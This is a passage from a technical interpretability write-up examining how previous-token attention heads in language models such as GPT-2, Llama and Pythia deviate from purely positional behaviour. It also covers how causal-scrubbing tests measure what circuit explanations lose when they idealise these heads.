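In the first three rows, content overrides position, as it does in the doubled-word failure in GPT-2 small. The last row involves an attention sink. A third kind of failure, not listed here, happens at the edges of the range of positions.

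### Skipping an apostrophe

The tokenizer splits "I’ve" into "I", two fragments of the curly apostrophe, and "ve". Neither fragment is a readable character. From "ve", L0H0 attends to "I", three places back, instead of to the second fragment, which is the previous token. It also does this to some extent from the next word, "been", although the previous token there is the ordinary "ve".

As a result, the position of "ve" carries a record of "I" instead of the fragment. This should make the standard induction circuit worse at predicting "ve" when the same apostrophe appears later, because an induction head at the second fragment attends to positions whose record matches that fragment, and the position of "ve" no longer does.

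The study doesn't explain why the head learned to do this. One guess is that a fragment is little help in predicting what follows. All curly quotes begin with the same two bytes in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, so the first fragment may not show which mark it is. The word before the apostrophe is more useful, since "I" can come before "’ve" or "’m" but not "’re".

### After "a" and "an"

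In a phrase like "as a result", L0H0 would attend from "result" to "as", so the position of "result" would receive information about "as" and less about "a", or none.

This may also be a way of passing on the more informative token. Thousands of words can follow "a", so seeing "result" after it once is weak evidence about what will follow the next "a". A copy of "as" stored at "result" could still help the model predict "result" after a second "as a". L0H0 copies "as" to the second "a" as usual, and an induction head there could match that copy with the one at "result". The study found that this model's induction heads use the last three tokens for both queries and keys, so such a match is possible, but nobody has tested it for this phrase.

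A weakness of this guess is that "the" isn't on the list, though it is as common and uninformative as "a". A general penalty on common tokens, like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's L0H7, would put "the" on the list too. Either L0H0 treats the two words differently, or the researchers left "the" out.

### On full stops and "to"

Here the current token causes L0H0 to attend somewhere other than the previous token. The residual stream at "to" already contains "to", so when L0H0 attends to that position, it moves no information from elsewhere in the text, and the record of the previous token becomes weaker.

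The loss may not matter much. The record helps an induction head predict "to", but "to" is so common after words like "going" that the model can often predict it from that word alone. The same could be true of many full stops, though this whole argument is also conjecture.

The pattern could arise because the key of "to" attracts attention from any position, or because its query favours offset 0. Attention from the tokens that follow would distinguish the two. If the key is responsible, the next token should attend to "to" even more strongly than it normally attends to the previous token, and the token after that might attend two places back. Later tokens should behave normally if the query is responsible.

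(At one point the study describes "." and "to" as leading the head to the *previous* token. This looks like a slip, because attending there would be typical behaviour, and the study elsewhere describes the head as attending to the current token in both cases.)

### Testing a rule with two classes

The researchers turned the first three rows of the table into a rule. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or a piece of one of the listed quote characters, or if the current token is "." or "to". All other positions are typical. They then used causal scrubbing to test whether this distinction captures what matters about how L0H0's attention changes.

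The test works on the keys of the layer 1 induction heads, which read L0H0's output. The version without the rule takes L0H0's attention pattern at each position from the same position in a different text. This can cause problems even at ordinary tokens: if the other text has "a" just before that position, the substituted pattern attends two places back, and the induction head loses a record it would normally have. The version with the rule takes a pattern only from a text in which the same position belongs to the same class.

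The study reports the share of the loss recovered, where 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on the wrong text and 100% is the loss of the intact model. It evaluates only predictions that follow tokens where induction tends to help.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing the keys only | 91% | 94% |
| Scrubbing queries, keys and values | 86% | 89% |

These figures come from the study's lists of results. Its text gives different figures for the keys, an improvement from 94% to 97%, but the gain is the same three points.

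The three-point gain is small, but it closes three-fifths of the gap between 86% and 91%. An earlier version reached 91% overall when it let L0H0 and three other first-layer heads keep their real attention patterns, so some of that gap comes from the other three heads. For a rule with only two classes, this is good evidence that the exceptions depend on the tokens and that the induction heads are sensitive to these exceptions.

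The test gives less support to the explanation for "I’ve". It keeps information from the current token and the two before it, but replaces information from earlier tokens with information from the other text. The "I" that "ve" attends to is three tokens back, so a record of it couldn't have contributed to the gain. More of the gain may have come from keeping atypical patterns away from ordinary positions.

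The researchers call the rule "clearly somewhat wrong". It treats all atypical positions alike, so it can give a full stop the attention pattern of a word that follows "a", making the head attend two places back when it should attend to the full stop itself. It also misses other contexts in which the head's attention varies, such as "been" in the example above, which it counts as typical. The researchers thought the rule would be easy to improve but kept it for simplicity. Giving each trigger its own class would be an obvious first step.

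### When attention goes to the start of the text

The start marker that " Barcelona" attends to is a typical attention sink. Such a token often receives more than half of the attention from later positions in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, according to *the curious case of the bos token*.

A sink competes with the previous token for attention, as any other token does. Suppose the previous token has a score of 4, the start marker has a score of 2, and all other scores are far lower. The previous token gets 0.88 of the attention. If a different previous token has a score of 1 instead, the marker gets 0.73. If the token two places back had the second-highest score instead of the marker, it would get most of this attention. The same content effect could therefore shift a head's attention two places back in one sentence and to the start of the text in another, and one example isn't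 enough to show what happened at " Barcelona".

A head that looks two places back gives later heads a record of the wrong token, while a head that attends to a sink may write almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes sinks as approximate no-ops and supports this with the Gemma 7B apostrophe head from the previous section, whose value vector is shortest for the start marker and longest for the apostrophe. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement from GPT-2 medium in which the first token's value vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. The length matters less for L0H0, a first-layer head in a model that keeps position out of the values, because the start marker has the same value in every text and so can't carry information about the current one.

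Whether a sink counts against calling a head positional depends on what attracts the attention:

- In GPT-2 small, it is mainly the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token the second position's embedding, and the attention it received in layers 4 to 11 fell to 3% of its normal level. When they removed the token's own embedding instead, 99.7% of the attention remained.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, the first position is again enough in most layers. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. Removing the start marker, so that an ordinary token came first, reduced the share of such heads from 94% to 89%, with almost all of the change in the first two layers.
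- In Mistral 7B, the marker itself is essential. Removing it reduced the share from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which leaves the first token out of view for much of a long text, so the model never learns to use the position.

L0H0 gives the marker much more attention from some tokens than from others. If it always gave the first position the same share of its attention, such as 0.3, whatever the tokens were, it could still be purely positional.

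The way Llama forms its attention sink could also limit what previous-token heads in later layers copy from the first token. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output doesn't mix in other tokens. Peng and colleagues find that the MLPs in the first two layers respond to this difference by producing a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction in every text. This vector obscures most of the information the first position held before. A later head could then attend from the second token to the first, as a previous-token head should, and still copy very little about the first word. A previous-token head in the first layer would avoid the problem, since it reads the first token before the MLPs have changed it.

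### At the edges of the position range

Some failures depend on a token's position in the text. For example, the position-position score of a first-layer head in GPT-2 goes flat at the last position, as described in an earlier section. A head with such failures can still be purely positional, like head C in the second section.

The clearest case at the other end is L0H3, the previous-token head that earlier sections compared with and without its token embeddings. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that, with position embeddings alone, L0H3 can't attend from position 1 to position 0. Because of the mask, position 1 can then attend only to itself.

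With the token embeddings restored, the average pattern looks normal again. This may be because position 0 usually holds the start marker, whose token embedding attracts attention in L0H3. If so, the head attends from position 1 to the previous token based on content, even though it uses position almost everywhere else.

The post then tests what happens when an ordinary token is at position 0. Each sequence contains the token pair A B and ends with a second A, so an induction head should predict B.

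| Start of the sequence | Average probability of B after the second A |
|---|---|
| Start marker, A, B | 0.055 |
| A, B | 0.0000072 |

With A at position 0, the probability falls by a factor of about 7,600, to below the 0.00002 that a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give. The induction head's attention changes accordingly. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a related post that identifies this head as L1H6, always puts the start marker at position 0, so the failure never occurs in its experiments.

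The post leaves open whether the problem lies in L0H3's inability to look back to position 0, in the value that L0H3 reads from position 0, or in the queries and keys of the induction head. The most likely underlying cause, according to the post, is that the model's training texts started with the marker, so there is little reason to expect the model to work properly without one.

The comparison can't separate these explanations, because it moves A to position 0 and removes the marker at the same time. Removing the marker can itself have wide effects. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* finds that removing it makes the attention maps in Gemma 7B much smoother. According to the documentation for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, adding a marker often makes even GPT-2 more stable, although GPT-2 wasn't trained with one at the start of each text.

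A third sequence with no start marker, a random token at position 0, and A and B at positions 1 and 2 would help separate the effect of the missing marker from that of position 0. If the model still predicted B, the missing marker alone wouldn't explain the failure, and position 0 would be the likelier cause. If the prediction failed again, the missing marker would be enough to break the circuit, even with A in a position that L0H3 can normally find.

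## Do some heads follow words rather than positions?

A head that attends to the previous word and one that attends to the previous token look the same on a heatmap unless the tokenizer splits a word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The table shows which token a head would attend to in "Her unhappiness grew fast" under four simple rules.

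| Current token | Previous token | Previous token, same word only | Start of the word | Previous whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| un | Her | – | un | Her |
| h | un | un | un | Her |
| appiness | h | h | un | Her |
| grew | appiness | – | grew | appiness |
| fast | grew | – | fast | grew |

A dash means the rule gives no target, so the attention would probably go to a sink. If the previous word is split into pieces, "previous whole word" here means the last piece.

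Only the previous-token rule is purely positional, because the other three depend on where words begin, though they can also use position. Many tokenizers mark the start of a word with a leading space, so a head could attend one place back when the current token has no leading space and to a sink when it does. Whether such a head attends to the previous token would depend on the current token's content, but it would still locate the previous token by position.

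### Heads that join the pieces of a word

Some heads in Llama 2-7B move information mainly between pieces of the same word. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, call them subword merging heads, a type earlier research had found in translation models. They measured how much each part of the model contributed at every token in 1,000 web sentences. Contributions at the first pieces of words clustered separately from those at later pieces, which suggested that some components specialise in one or the other.

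They classify heads by influence instead of attention, because a head can attend strongly to a token and still copy very little from it. If $y$ is the residual stream after the attention layer, and $z_j$ is what a head adds to it from token $j$, that token's influence is proportional to

$$\max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The formula measures how much closer $z_j$ is to $y$ than a vector of zeros would be.

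In a previous-token head, by their definition, more than half of the influence comes from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. A subword merging head has to meet two conditions:

- At later pieces of a word, more than half of its influence comes from earlier pieces of the same word, in at least 70% of cases.
- At the first piece of a word, its total influence is at most 0.005%, again in at least 70% of cases.

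A strict previous-token head would always meet the condition for later pieces, because the token before a later piece belongs to the same word. But it would fail the condition for first pieces, which requires a merging head to be almost inactive on them. Ferrando and Voita find merging heads in the early layers, where they are among the most influential heads. Their definition counts all earlier pieces together, so a merging head could follow either the same-word rule or the start-of-word rule.

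The blog post *Tracing Typos in LLMs* describes a similar head, L0H3 in Llama-3.2-1B. The intact model defines "comptuer" as a computer, but with L0H3's output set to zero, it gives the definition "to be a part of something". Removing the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos, which is consistent with the head being active mainly in split words. But the post describes its author's first interpretability project, and the final comparison of heads used only typos that swap a word's first two letters.

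Attention averaged over whole layers also differs between words split into two tokens and one-token words. Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text and measured how much the second token attended to the first in Llama 2-7B. They compared this with the attention from one-token words to the token before them. Attention within split words was substantially higher in the first two or three layers and lower in later layers. If every head were purely positional, these averages should be about the same. The result doesn't show how many heads cause the difference, or whether they respond to word boundaries or just to familiar pairs of tokens, as L0H7 in GPT-2 does in Kamoda and colleagues' example of "iens" and " sap".

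A head can also matter more inside words without attending differently there. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are normally one token in Llama 2-7B. They paired splits that end in the same piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", and copied the layer 1 attention output at "or" from one run into the other. This moved the model's late-layer representation 50.8% of the way towards the other word, compared with 6.2% for the same swap in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

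The effect in split words came almost entirely from the values at the first piece. Swapping queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference. So the heads could be attending one token back in both kinds of text, and the information they copy could matter more in split words. The first piece of "poor" is more important to its meaning than an article is to the meaning of "cat".

Position encoding affects how early a model joins the pieces of a word. Busigin and Pinter measured the layer at which the last piece of a two-piece word first contains most of the information needed to represent the whole word. Six models with RoPE reached this point by layer 3, and five with learned position embeddings reached it between layers 5 and 10. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B share a tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J, which uses RoPE, reached it at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. Busigin and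 Pinter suggest that RoPE lets an early head select the preceding piece directly, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, even heads that specialise in joining word pieces rely on position to find the right piece.

### Do any heads look for the start of a word?

There is little direct evidence for heads that follow words rather than positions. Ferrando and Voita's merging heads might attend to the start of the word, but in a two-piece word the start is also the previous token, so the two behaviors can be told apart only in longer words.

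A head that follows words wouldn't be hard to build. Suppose a head's score falls by 1 for each place back and rises by 4 for any token with a leading space. In " Her unhappiness grew", split into " Her", " un", "h", "appiness" and " grew", the head at "appiness" would put 0.64 of its attention on " un", 0.24 on " Her", and little on "h". At " grew", it would put 0.93 on the current token, because that token starts a word.

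Busigin and Pinter's results on words split into more pieces offer indirect evidence about whether Llama 2-7B does something like this. The last piece of a three-piece word contained most of the necessary information by layer 5 when the two words being compared differed in their first piece, but by layer 3 when they differed in the middle piece. A start-of-word head would attend to the first piece directly, so the extra distance shouldn't matter. They also find that middle pieces relay information about the first piece, each about one layer later than the piece before it, as a chain of one-token steps would.

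The relays don't seem to carry all of the first piece's information. In five-piece words, replacing the activations at all the middle pieces in a single layer reduced the similarity to the intact word by at most 21%. Losing all of the first piece's information would probably reduce it more, since in two-piece words the similarity falls by more than half, from about 0.95 with the right first piece to 0.43 with the wrong one. Some information therefore probably reaches the last piece directly from further back, but the experiment doesn't identify the heads responsible or show whether they look for word starts.

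### A head for years, split words and newlines

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that often attends one token back, but only for certain content. They already knew it as a "line width" head, which helps the model keep track of how many characters a line contains. Using HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention patterns, they found three behaviours:

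- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit, it attends from the last three digits to the "1", as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- In split words, it frequently attends from one piece to another, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- At a newline, it attends to a previous newline, however long the line is.

In the examples with years and split words, the head attends at offset 1, so it could look like a previous-token head in a heatmap of a text full of dates and long words. Its newline behaviour has no fixed offset.

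Luger and colleagues identified the behaviours by reading examples, then checked whether the head's internal activations also differed between them. They collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head's output was largest, and used principal component analysis to plot each set of vectors along the directions in which it varied most. All three plots had separate clusters for years, split words and newlines. They had labelled the points using simple rules about the tokens, so the labels didn't depend on the clustering.

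They treat this analysis as a way to suggest hypotheses, because a direction can vary a lot without affecting attention scores. Selecting pairs by output size also leaves out cases where the head attends to something but writes little. A more direct test would split the head into separate heads, one per behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. They haven't run this test, but they are fairly confident that the three behaviours are distinct, and say that these account for most of the examples they saw.

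For tokens that form years, they also broke down individual attention scores into contributions from interpretable features of the two tokens. A feature for "1" at the attended token interacted with a feature for the three-digit ending at the current token. This suggested that the head would attend this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

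The cut-off is strong evidence of a content effect. In both 1986 and 1987, the "1" is one place back and belongs to the same number, so neither the previous-token rule nor the same-word rule can explain why the head treats the two numbers differently. The final three digits must matter too. But the sweep used a single prompt, and Luger and colleagues don't explain why the cut-off falls there.

### Putting words between a noun and its modifier

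In "marinated lamb", the word "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" could be doing so because "marinated" is the modifier or just because it is one token back. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested this in two models from the Pythia family, which uses RoPE, Pythia-14M (14 million parameters, 24 heads) and Pythia-410M (410 million parameters, 384 heads).

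The first sentences tested had a modifier directly before an ambiguous noun. In Pythia-14M, L2H1 gave the modifier an average of 0.76 of its attention, more than any other head did. L2H0's attention to the modifier also rose during training, at about the same time as the model got better at distinguishing the nouns' meanings.

One test compared each head's attention to the modifier with its attention to previous tokens in general. L2H1 attended significantly more to the modifier, including at the end of training. L2H0 did so earlier in training but not at the end. By this test, L2H1 looks more like a head that follows modifiers than L2H0 does.

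In another test, they put "sort of" or "kind of" between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", in 310 sentences. The two heads behaved quite differently:

| | L2H0 | L2H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more attention to modifiers than to previous tokens in general, at the end of training | no | yes |
| Attention from "lamb" in "friendly sort of lamb" | still goes to "friendly" | goes mainly to "of" |

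L2H1's attention to modifiers depended on their position. Its higher score in the comparison test shows that its attention varies with content, but a head can attend more strongly to some previous tokens than others without attending further back. L2H0's attention shifted from offset 1 to offset 3 and stayed on the same word, which a purely positional head couldn't do.

L2H0 may be skipping uninformative tokens rather than following modifiers. "Sort" and "of" are common words that add little meaning, so skipping them would also lead it back to "friendly". The head that skips apostrophe fragments to reach "I" does this. Other heads in Pythia-14M instead attended to the last inserted token, although they had mostly ignored the modifier when it was one place back. Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to common words.

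L2H0's behaviour also didn't extend to other kinds of clue. When a verb showed the meaning of the noun, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to the verb were mostly in the last layer. In the larger model, a few heads were more flexible. L0H6 and L0H13 kept attending to the modifier across the inserted phrase, and also attended to informative verbs and nouns.

Both heads in Pythia-14M affect how well the model separates meanings. Rivière and Trott disabled them by setting their query and key matrices to zero, then measured how well distances between the model's representations of a noun matched human judgements of whether two uses were related. On average over training, the model retained about 21 percentage points less of its normal performance than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer. Disabling L2H0 hurt performance earlier in training than disabling L2H1 did.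 A head that mostly attends one token back can therefore help with word meaning if the useful word is usually there. These tests used only the original sentences, so they don't show which head matters when the modifier is further away.

The contrast between L2H0 and L2H1 comes from a single training run. Rivière and Trott examined nine more runs of Pythia-14M and found that the head that attended most to modifiers was in layer 2 in about half of them and in layer 3 in the rest. They didn't repeat the insertion test on those runs.

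### Which inputs separate the rules?

The "sort of" test can't show whether L2H1 attends to the previous token or the previous whole word, because "of" is both. Separating these rules requires a word split into multiple tokens, such as "unhappiness", where a previous-word head would attend from "h" to the preceding word, "Her". A rule of attending to the first token of the current word is easier to distinguish from the previous-token rule, because at the first token of any word it selects the current token. But a subword merging head is almost inactive at first tokens, so testing whether it attends to the start of the word or just one token back requires a word of at least three tokens.

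If a text is made mostly of one-token words, perhaps one token in ten is a later piece of a split word. A perfect previous-word head would attend one place back from the other nine tokens, so its average attention at offset 1 would be 0.9, and most cut-offs would count it as a previous-token head. A perfect same-word head would average 0.1, so a search for previous-token heads would probably miss it, even though it attends one place back from every later piece of a word.

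Random sequences contain more of the useful cases, because many tokens in a typical vocabulary have no leading space, so they look like later pieces of words. A head that used spaces to find the previous word would often skip these pieces, so a high offset-1 score on random tokens is evidence against a head using that rule. It doesn't rule out a head that recognises real words by their pieces, because random sequences contain very few real words split into pieces.

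Busigin and Pinter's artificial splits could provide a cleaner test. When "table" is a single token in "the table", a previous-token head and a previous-word head should both attend from it to "the". If "table" is split into "ta" and "ble", a previous-token head should attend from "ble" to "ta", while a previous-word head should still attend to "the". Splitting the word into three pieces would also distinguish the same-word rule from the start-of-word rule at the last piece, without changing the sentence's wording.

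## What does a circuit explanation lose by treating the head as perfect?

The standard account of induction treats the previous-token head as an exact one-place shift, which leaves a record of only the previous token at every position. Real heads have exceptions, so the account must lose something. The 2022 causal-scrubbing study of L0H0, whose exceptions section six describes, comes closest to measuring how much. Ignoring L0H0's exceptions makes the explanation a few percentage points worse, which is far less than the effect of leaving out other heads.

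### How the test works

The two-layer attention-only model adds position vectors only to the queries and keys, so an induction head can match on tokens that L0H0 copied but not on copied positions. Two heads, L1H5 and L1H6, were identified as induction heads from their attention patterns.

They then chose which predictions to explain. For each token A, they compared two simple ways of guessing the next token. The first used only how often each token follows A in general. The second also raised the probability of B every time "A B" had already appeared in the text. They included the predictions made after A if the second had a clearly lower average loss (prediction error). Because this choice depends only on A, the set still contains many cases where A and the next token don't repeat an earlier pair.

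On these predictions, the intact model has a loss of 0.160, and running only the induction heads on an unrelated text raises it to 0.213. These are the 100% and 0% points of the score used in section six. If $L$ is the loss after replacing everything the hypothesis calls unimportant, then

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

A score of 35% therefore means a loss of about 0.194. The score can go below zero, or above 100% if the altered model predicts better than the intact one, so it isn't a true fraction. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the series that introduced the method, calls it "not very meaningful as a fraction". The score can be used to rank hypotheses, but a score of 50% doesn't mean that a hypothesis explains half of the mechanism.

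### The textbook circuit and its repairs

In the textbook account, the induction heads' values come only from the attended token's embedding, their queries only from the current token's embedding, and their keys only from L0H0. To test the claim about an input, the study replaces everything else that feeds that input with activations from the unrelated text.

For the keys, the study also idealised L0H0. The head's attention pattern came from the unrelated text, and only the value at the previous position came from the real one. If L0H0 gave 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the current token in the unrelated text, its idealised output would be

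$$0.9\,v_{\text{previous}}^{\text{real}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{current}}^{\text{unrelated}}$$

The table shows the scores for this version and for four refinements.

| Version | What it changes | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1 | Adds all the first-layer heads' outputs from the current token and, for keys, the previous one | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
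| Refinement 2 | Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Refinement 3 | Runs L0H0, L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refinement 4 | Goes back to refinement 2, but in the queries treats L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Refinement 1 rests on the idea that many first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token. Each of these heads adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream, in much the same way every time. The textbook account leaves out these copies, but the induction heads seem to have learned to read them along with the original embedding.

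Refinement 2 allows longer matches. In the *Harry Potter* example, " D" and "urs" both match the earlier "Dursley", which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. A three-token window was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

The last two refinements address a side effect of the method. L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 often attend to every copy of the current token, so from the last " Democratic" in a passage, L0H2 attends to all the earlier ones. Copies of a token have identical values in this model's first layer, so the output is the same as if the head attended only to the current token. But an attention pattern borrowed from another text puts the weight in the wrong places, because that text's repeats fall elsewhere. Refinement 3 avoids this by leaving these heads and L0H0 unchanged, so it includes no claim about what they do. Refinement 4 replaces the three heads with a simple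 description and loses almost nothing on the queries.

### How much of the shortfall belongs to L0H0?

The total is only 35%, but most of the shortfall does not come from idealising the previous-token head. The queries are the weakest part, at 51%, and the textbook account of them does not involve L0H0. Describing three other heads correctly raises the queries to 97%.

The keys score 79% with an idealised L0H0, so a perfect previous-token head accounts for most of their performance. The missing 21 points reflect two assumptions together, that L0H0 is the only head that matters and that its attention ignores the text. Refinements 1 and 2 recover 12 of these points while still taking every attention pattern from the unrelated text, so those 12 points can't come from L0H0 responding to particular tokens.

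What remains is the difference between refinements 3 and 4, which is 6 points for the keys and 5 overall. As section six noted, some of this belongs to the other three heads that refinement 3 restores. The two-class rule for L0H0's exceptions, which changed only L0H0, gained 3 points overall. A fair estimate is that ignoring the exceptions costs about three to five points, or 0.0016 to 0.0027 in loss. The textbook account as a whole falls short by 65 points. (The scores needn't add up exactly, since repairing one input can change how much another matters.)

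Even this estimate doesn't exactly measure the loss from treating L0H0 as perfect. A perfect head would always give the previous token all of its attention, but the idealised L0H0 also has the other text's exceptions, which could make the idealisation look worse than it is.

The study had a tool for a cleaner test, since it is how refinement 4 handles the other three heads. Write L0H0's output $h$ as

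$$h = h_{\text{prev}} + (h - h_{\text{prev}})$$

where $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the output the head would have if it attended only to the previous token. Then compute $h_{\text{prev}}$ on the real text and take the difference in brackets from the unrelated one. The record of the previous token would always survive, with some noise added, and the score would show how much the exceptions matter. The study didn't run this version.

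### A stricter test on every token

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested related hypotheses on a two-layer model of the same design, with the same three heads in the same roles. Their method, path patching, also replaces the parts that are unimportant under a hypothesis with activations from another text, but they scored the result more strictly. They included every token of ordinary web text, not just those where induction tends to help, and they averaged the *absolute* change in loss at each token.

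The absolute change matters because gains and losses can otherwise cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) shows that the method can accept false hypotheses when the altered model does better on some inputs and worse on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". After the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" again. A version with weaker induction does better on "Jazz", so averaging the plain losses would reward it even though it is a worse copy of the model.

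| Version | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook circuit, with L0H0 unaltered | 28.2% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads' outputs from the current or previous token | 48.6% |
| Lets queries and keys use three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Lets L1H5's keys also use the token being attended to | 73.5% |

The top row is the most relevant to L0H0. There, the head keeps its real attention pattern and may copy from any token it can see. The textbook circuit still explains only 28.2%, and its claim about the keys alone explains only 53.3%, so almost half of what goes into the keys is left unexplained even with L0H0's exceptions included. When the researchers then limited the keys to the previous token but let all the first-layer heads carry it, the figure for the keys rose slightly to 55.8%. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate what is lost by idealising L0H0, but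 it gives no sign that the loss is large.

The last row corrects the description of a different head, L1H5. This head appears to do induction and also something simpler, which the paper calls parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that are likely to be repeated, such as names, regardless of what came before them. This requires the keys to include the identity of the attended token, which the textbook account leaves out. Adding it gained 18 points.

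The score also depends heavily on which tokens are used. For the version that uses three recent tokens, the paper's figures for unexplained loss imply that 76% is explained on the tokens from the 2022 study, where induction tends to help, and 44% on all tokens. The 44% doesn't match the 55.2% given for the same version elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference. Because the score varies this much with the same hypothesis and model, a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers.

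### Redirecting one head in GPT-2

L0H0 is the only clear previous-token head in its model. GPT-2 small has several, so an error in one of them has a different effect. The August 2023 analysis of GPT-2's previous-token heads tested this by editing the attention of L4H11, the clearest of them.

The prompt contains "ninja" followed by "turtle", with "pirate" elsewhere, and ends with a second "ninja". GPT-2 predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. Normally L4H11 should leave the record of "ninja" at "turtle". The edit redirected the head's attention so that the record would appear at "pirate" instead. When the head's output was also doubled, the model predicted "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%.

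This is good causal evidence that later heads use L4H11's record to decide what to copy. But without the doubling, redirecting the attention barely changed the probabilities. The analysis suggests that earlier previous-token heads had also left the correct record, so L4H11's signal had to be stronger to outweigh theirs. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a similar redundancy in a small model and warn that removing a single head can make it look unimportant when other heads do the same job.

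If that explanation is right, treating L4H11 as perfect would have been harmless on this prompt, because the model's output hardly changes when L4H11 alone is wrong. This protection only works if the heads make different mistakes. A doubled word, as in section four, could cause errors in both L2H2 and L4H11, and an explanation that treats all the heads as perfect could then be wrong about the output.

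The edit is also only one example. Doubling a head's output takes the model outside its normal range, and the analysis doesn't report a control that doubles the output without redirecting the attention, which would show how much of the change comes from the doubling alone.

### The previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* names L4H11 and L2H2 as previous-token heads in the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which the model uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the paper, the previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went". Induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went", and their output helps later heads avoid repeating "John". The researchers found L4H11 and L2H2 by looking for heads that affect the answer through the induction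 heads' keys.

With the heads outside it switched off, the circuit of 26 heads reaches 87% of the full model's performance, measured by how much higher the model scores the correct name than the repeated one. This result doesn't test each head's label, because the circuit runs L4H11 and L2H2 with their real attention patterns, including any exceptions to the label. Testing the label would require replacing the heads with what it describes, as the causal-scrubbing study did with L0H0.

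The knockouts have the same limit. They show that the two heads matter for this task, but not how often the heads attend one token back. The intact circuit's score difference is 3.10 according to the main text, or 2.62 according to the table of knockouts. It falls to 2.28 without L2H2, 1.75 without L4H11, and 1.31 without both, so the two heads together account for at least half of it. Much of the rest probably comes from other heads in the circuit that detect the repeated name without needing a previous-token head.

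The task also requires little of the heads. The paper builds its sentences from 15 templates, each used with the two names in either order, and every name is a single token. The token after the first mention of the repeated name is always "and", "went", "had", "were", "got" or "found". For the circuit claim to hold, L4H11 and L2H2 only need to attend one place back from these six words, to a name. No doubled word, split word or apostrophe appears at that position. Because the task is so narrow, treating the heads as perfect probably loses little here, but the circuit results don't show how the heads behave in other text. The paper's check on random tokens, where the two heads have the highest previous-token scores in the model, doesn't show this either.

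The circuit may also leave out something connected with these heads. The researchers searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest difference they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's normal score difference of 3.56. All four groups they list include L4H11, L2H2 or both. Each group also contains other heads, so this isn't evidence against the previous-token label, but it would be worth checking whether the full model, unlike the circuit, has substitutes for the previous-token heads.

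### When is the name good enough?

The case for just calling L0H0 a previous-token head is that every useful description leaves something out. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives a principled version of this argument. When a component does one main thing imperfectly, we can split its output into that main part and an error, and explain only the main part. This works as long as the error has no structure that the rest of the model uses.

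L0H0 doesn't fully meet that condition, because the two-class rule captures structure in the head's errors that affects the induction heads. But the rule gains only three points. Someone who wants to know roughly how the model continues a repeated phrase loses very little by ignoring the rule, and gains more by learning about the other first-layer heads.

The name is also useful for predicting what happens in larger models. If previous-token heads supply the records that induction needs, removing enough of them should stop induction. Xu removed eight or nine such heads at a time from three models with about a billion active parameters, and accuracy on synthetic induction fell from between 1% and 5% to zero or nearly zero. This is limited evidence because accuracy was so low before the removal and, in one of the models, OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of it.

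*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a stronger result in Gemma-2 9B. Given examples in which every sum is one too high, the model learns to add the extra one. Removing its previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition. The paper also found that each of these heads conveys different information, which their shared name doesn't indicate.

A label based on attention patterns becomes a problem when it is treated as a claim about a mechanism. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) handle this well in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They identify induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by their attention, state in a footnote that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification, and keep the name "for simplicity".

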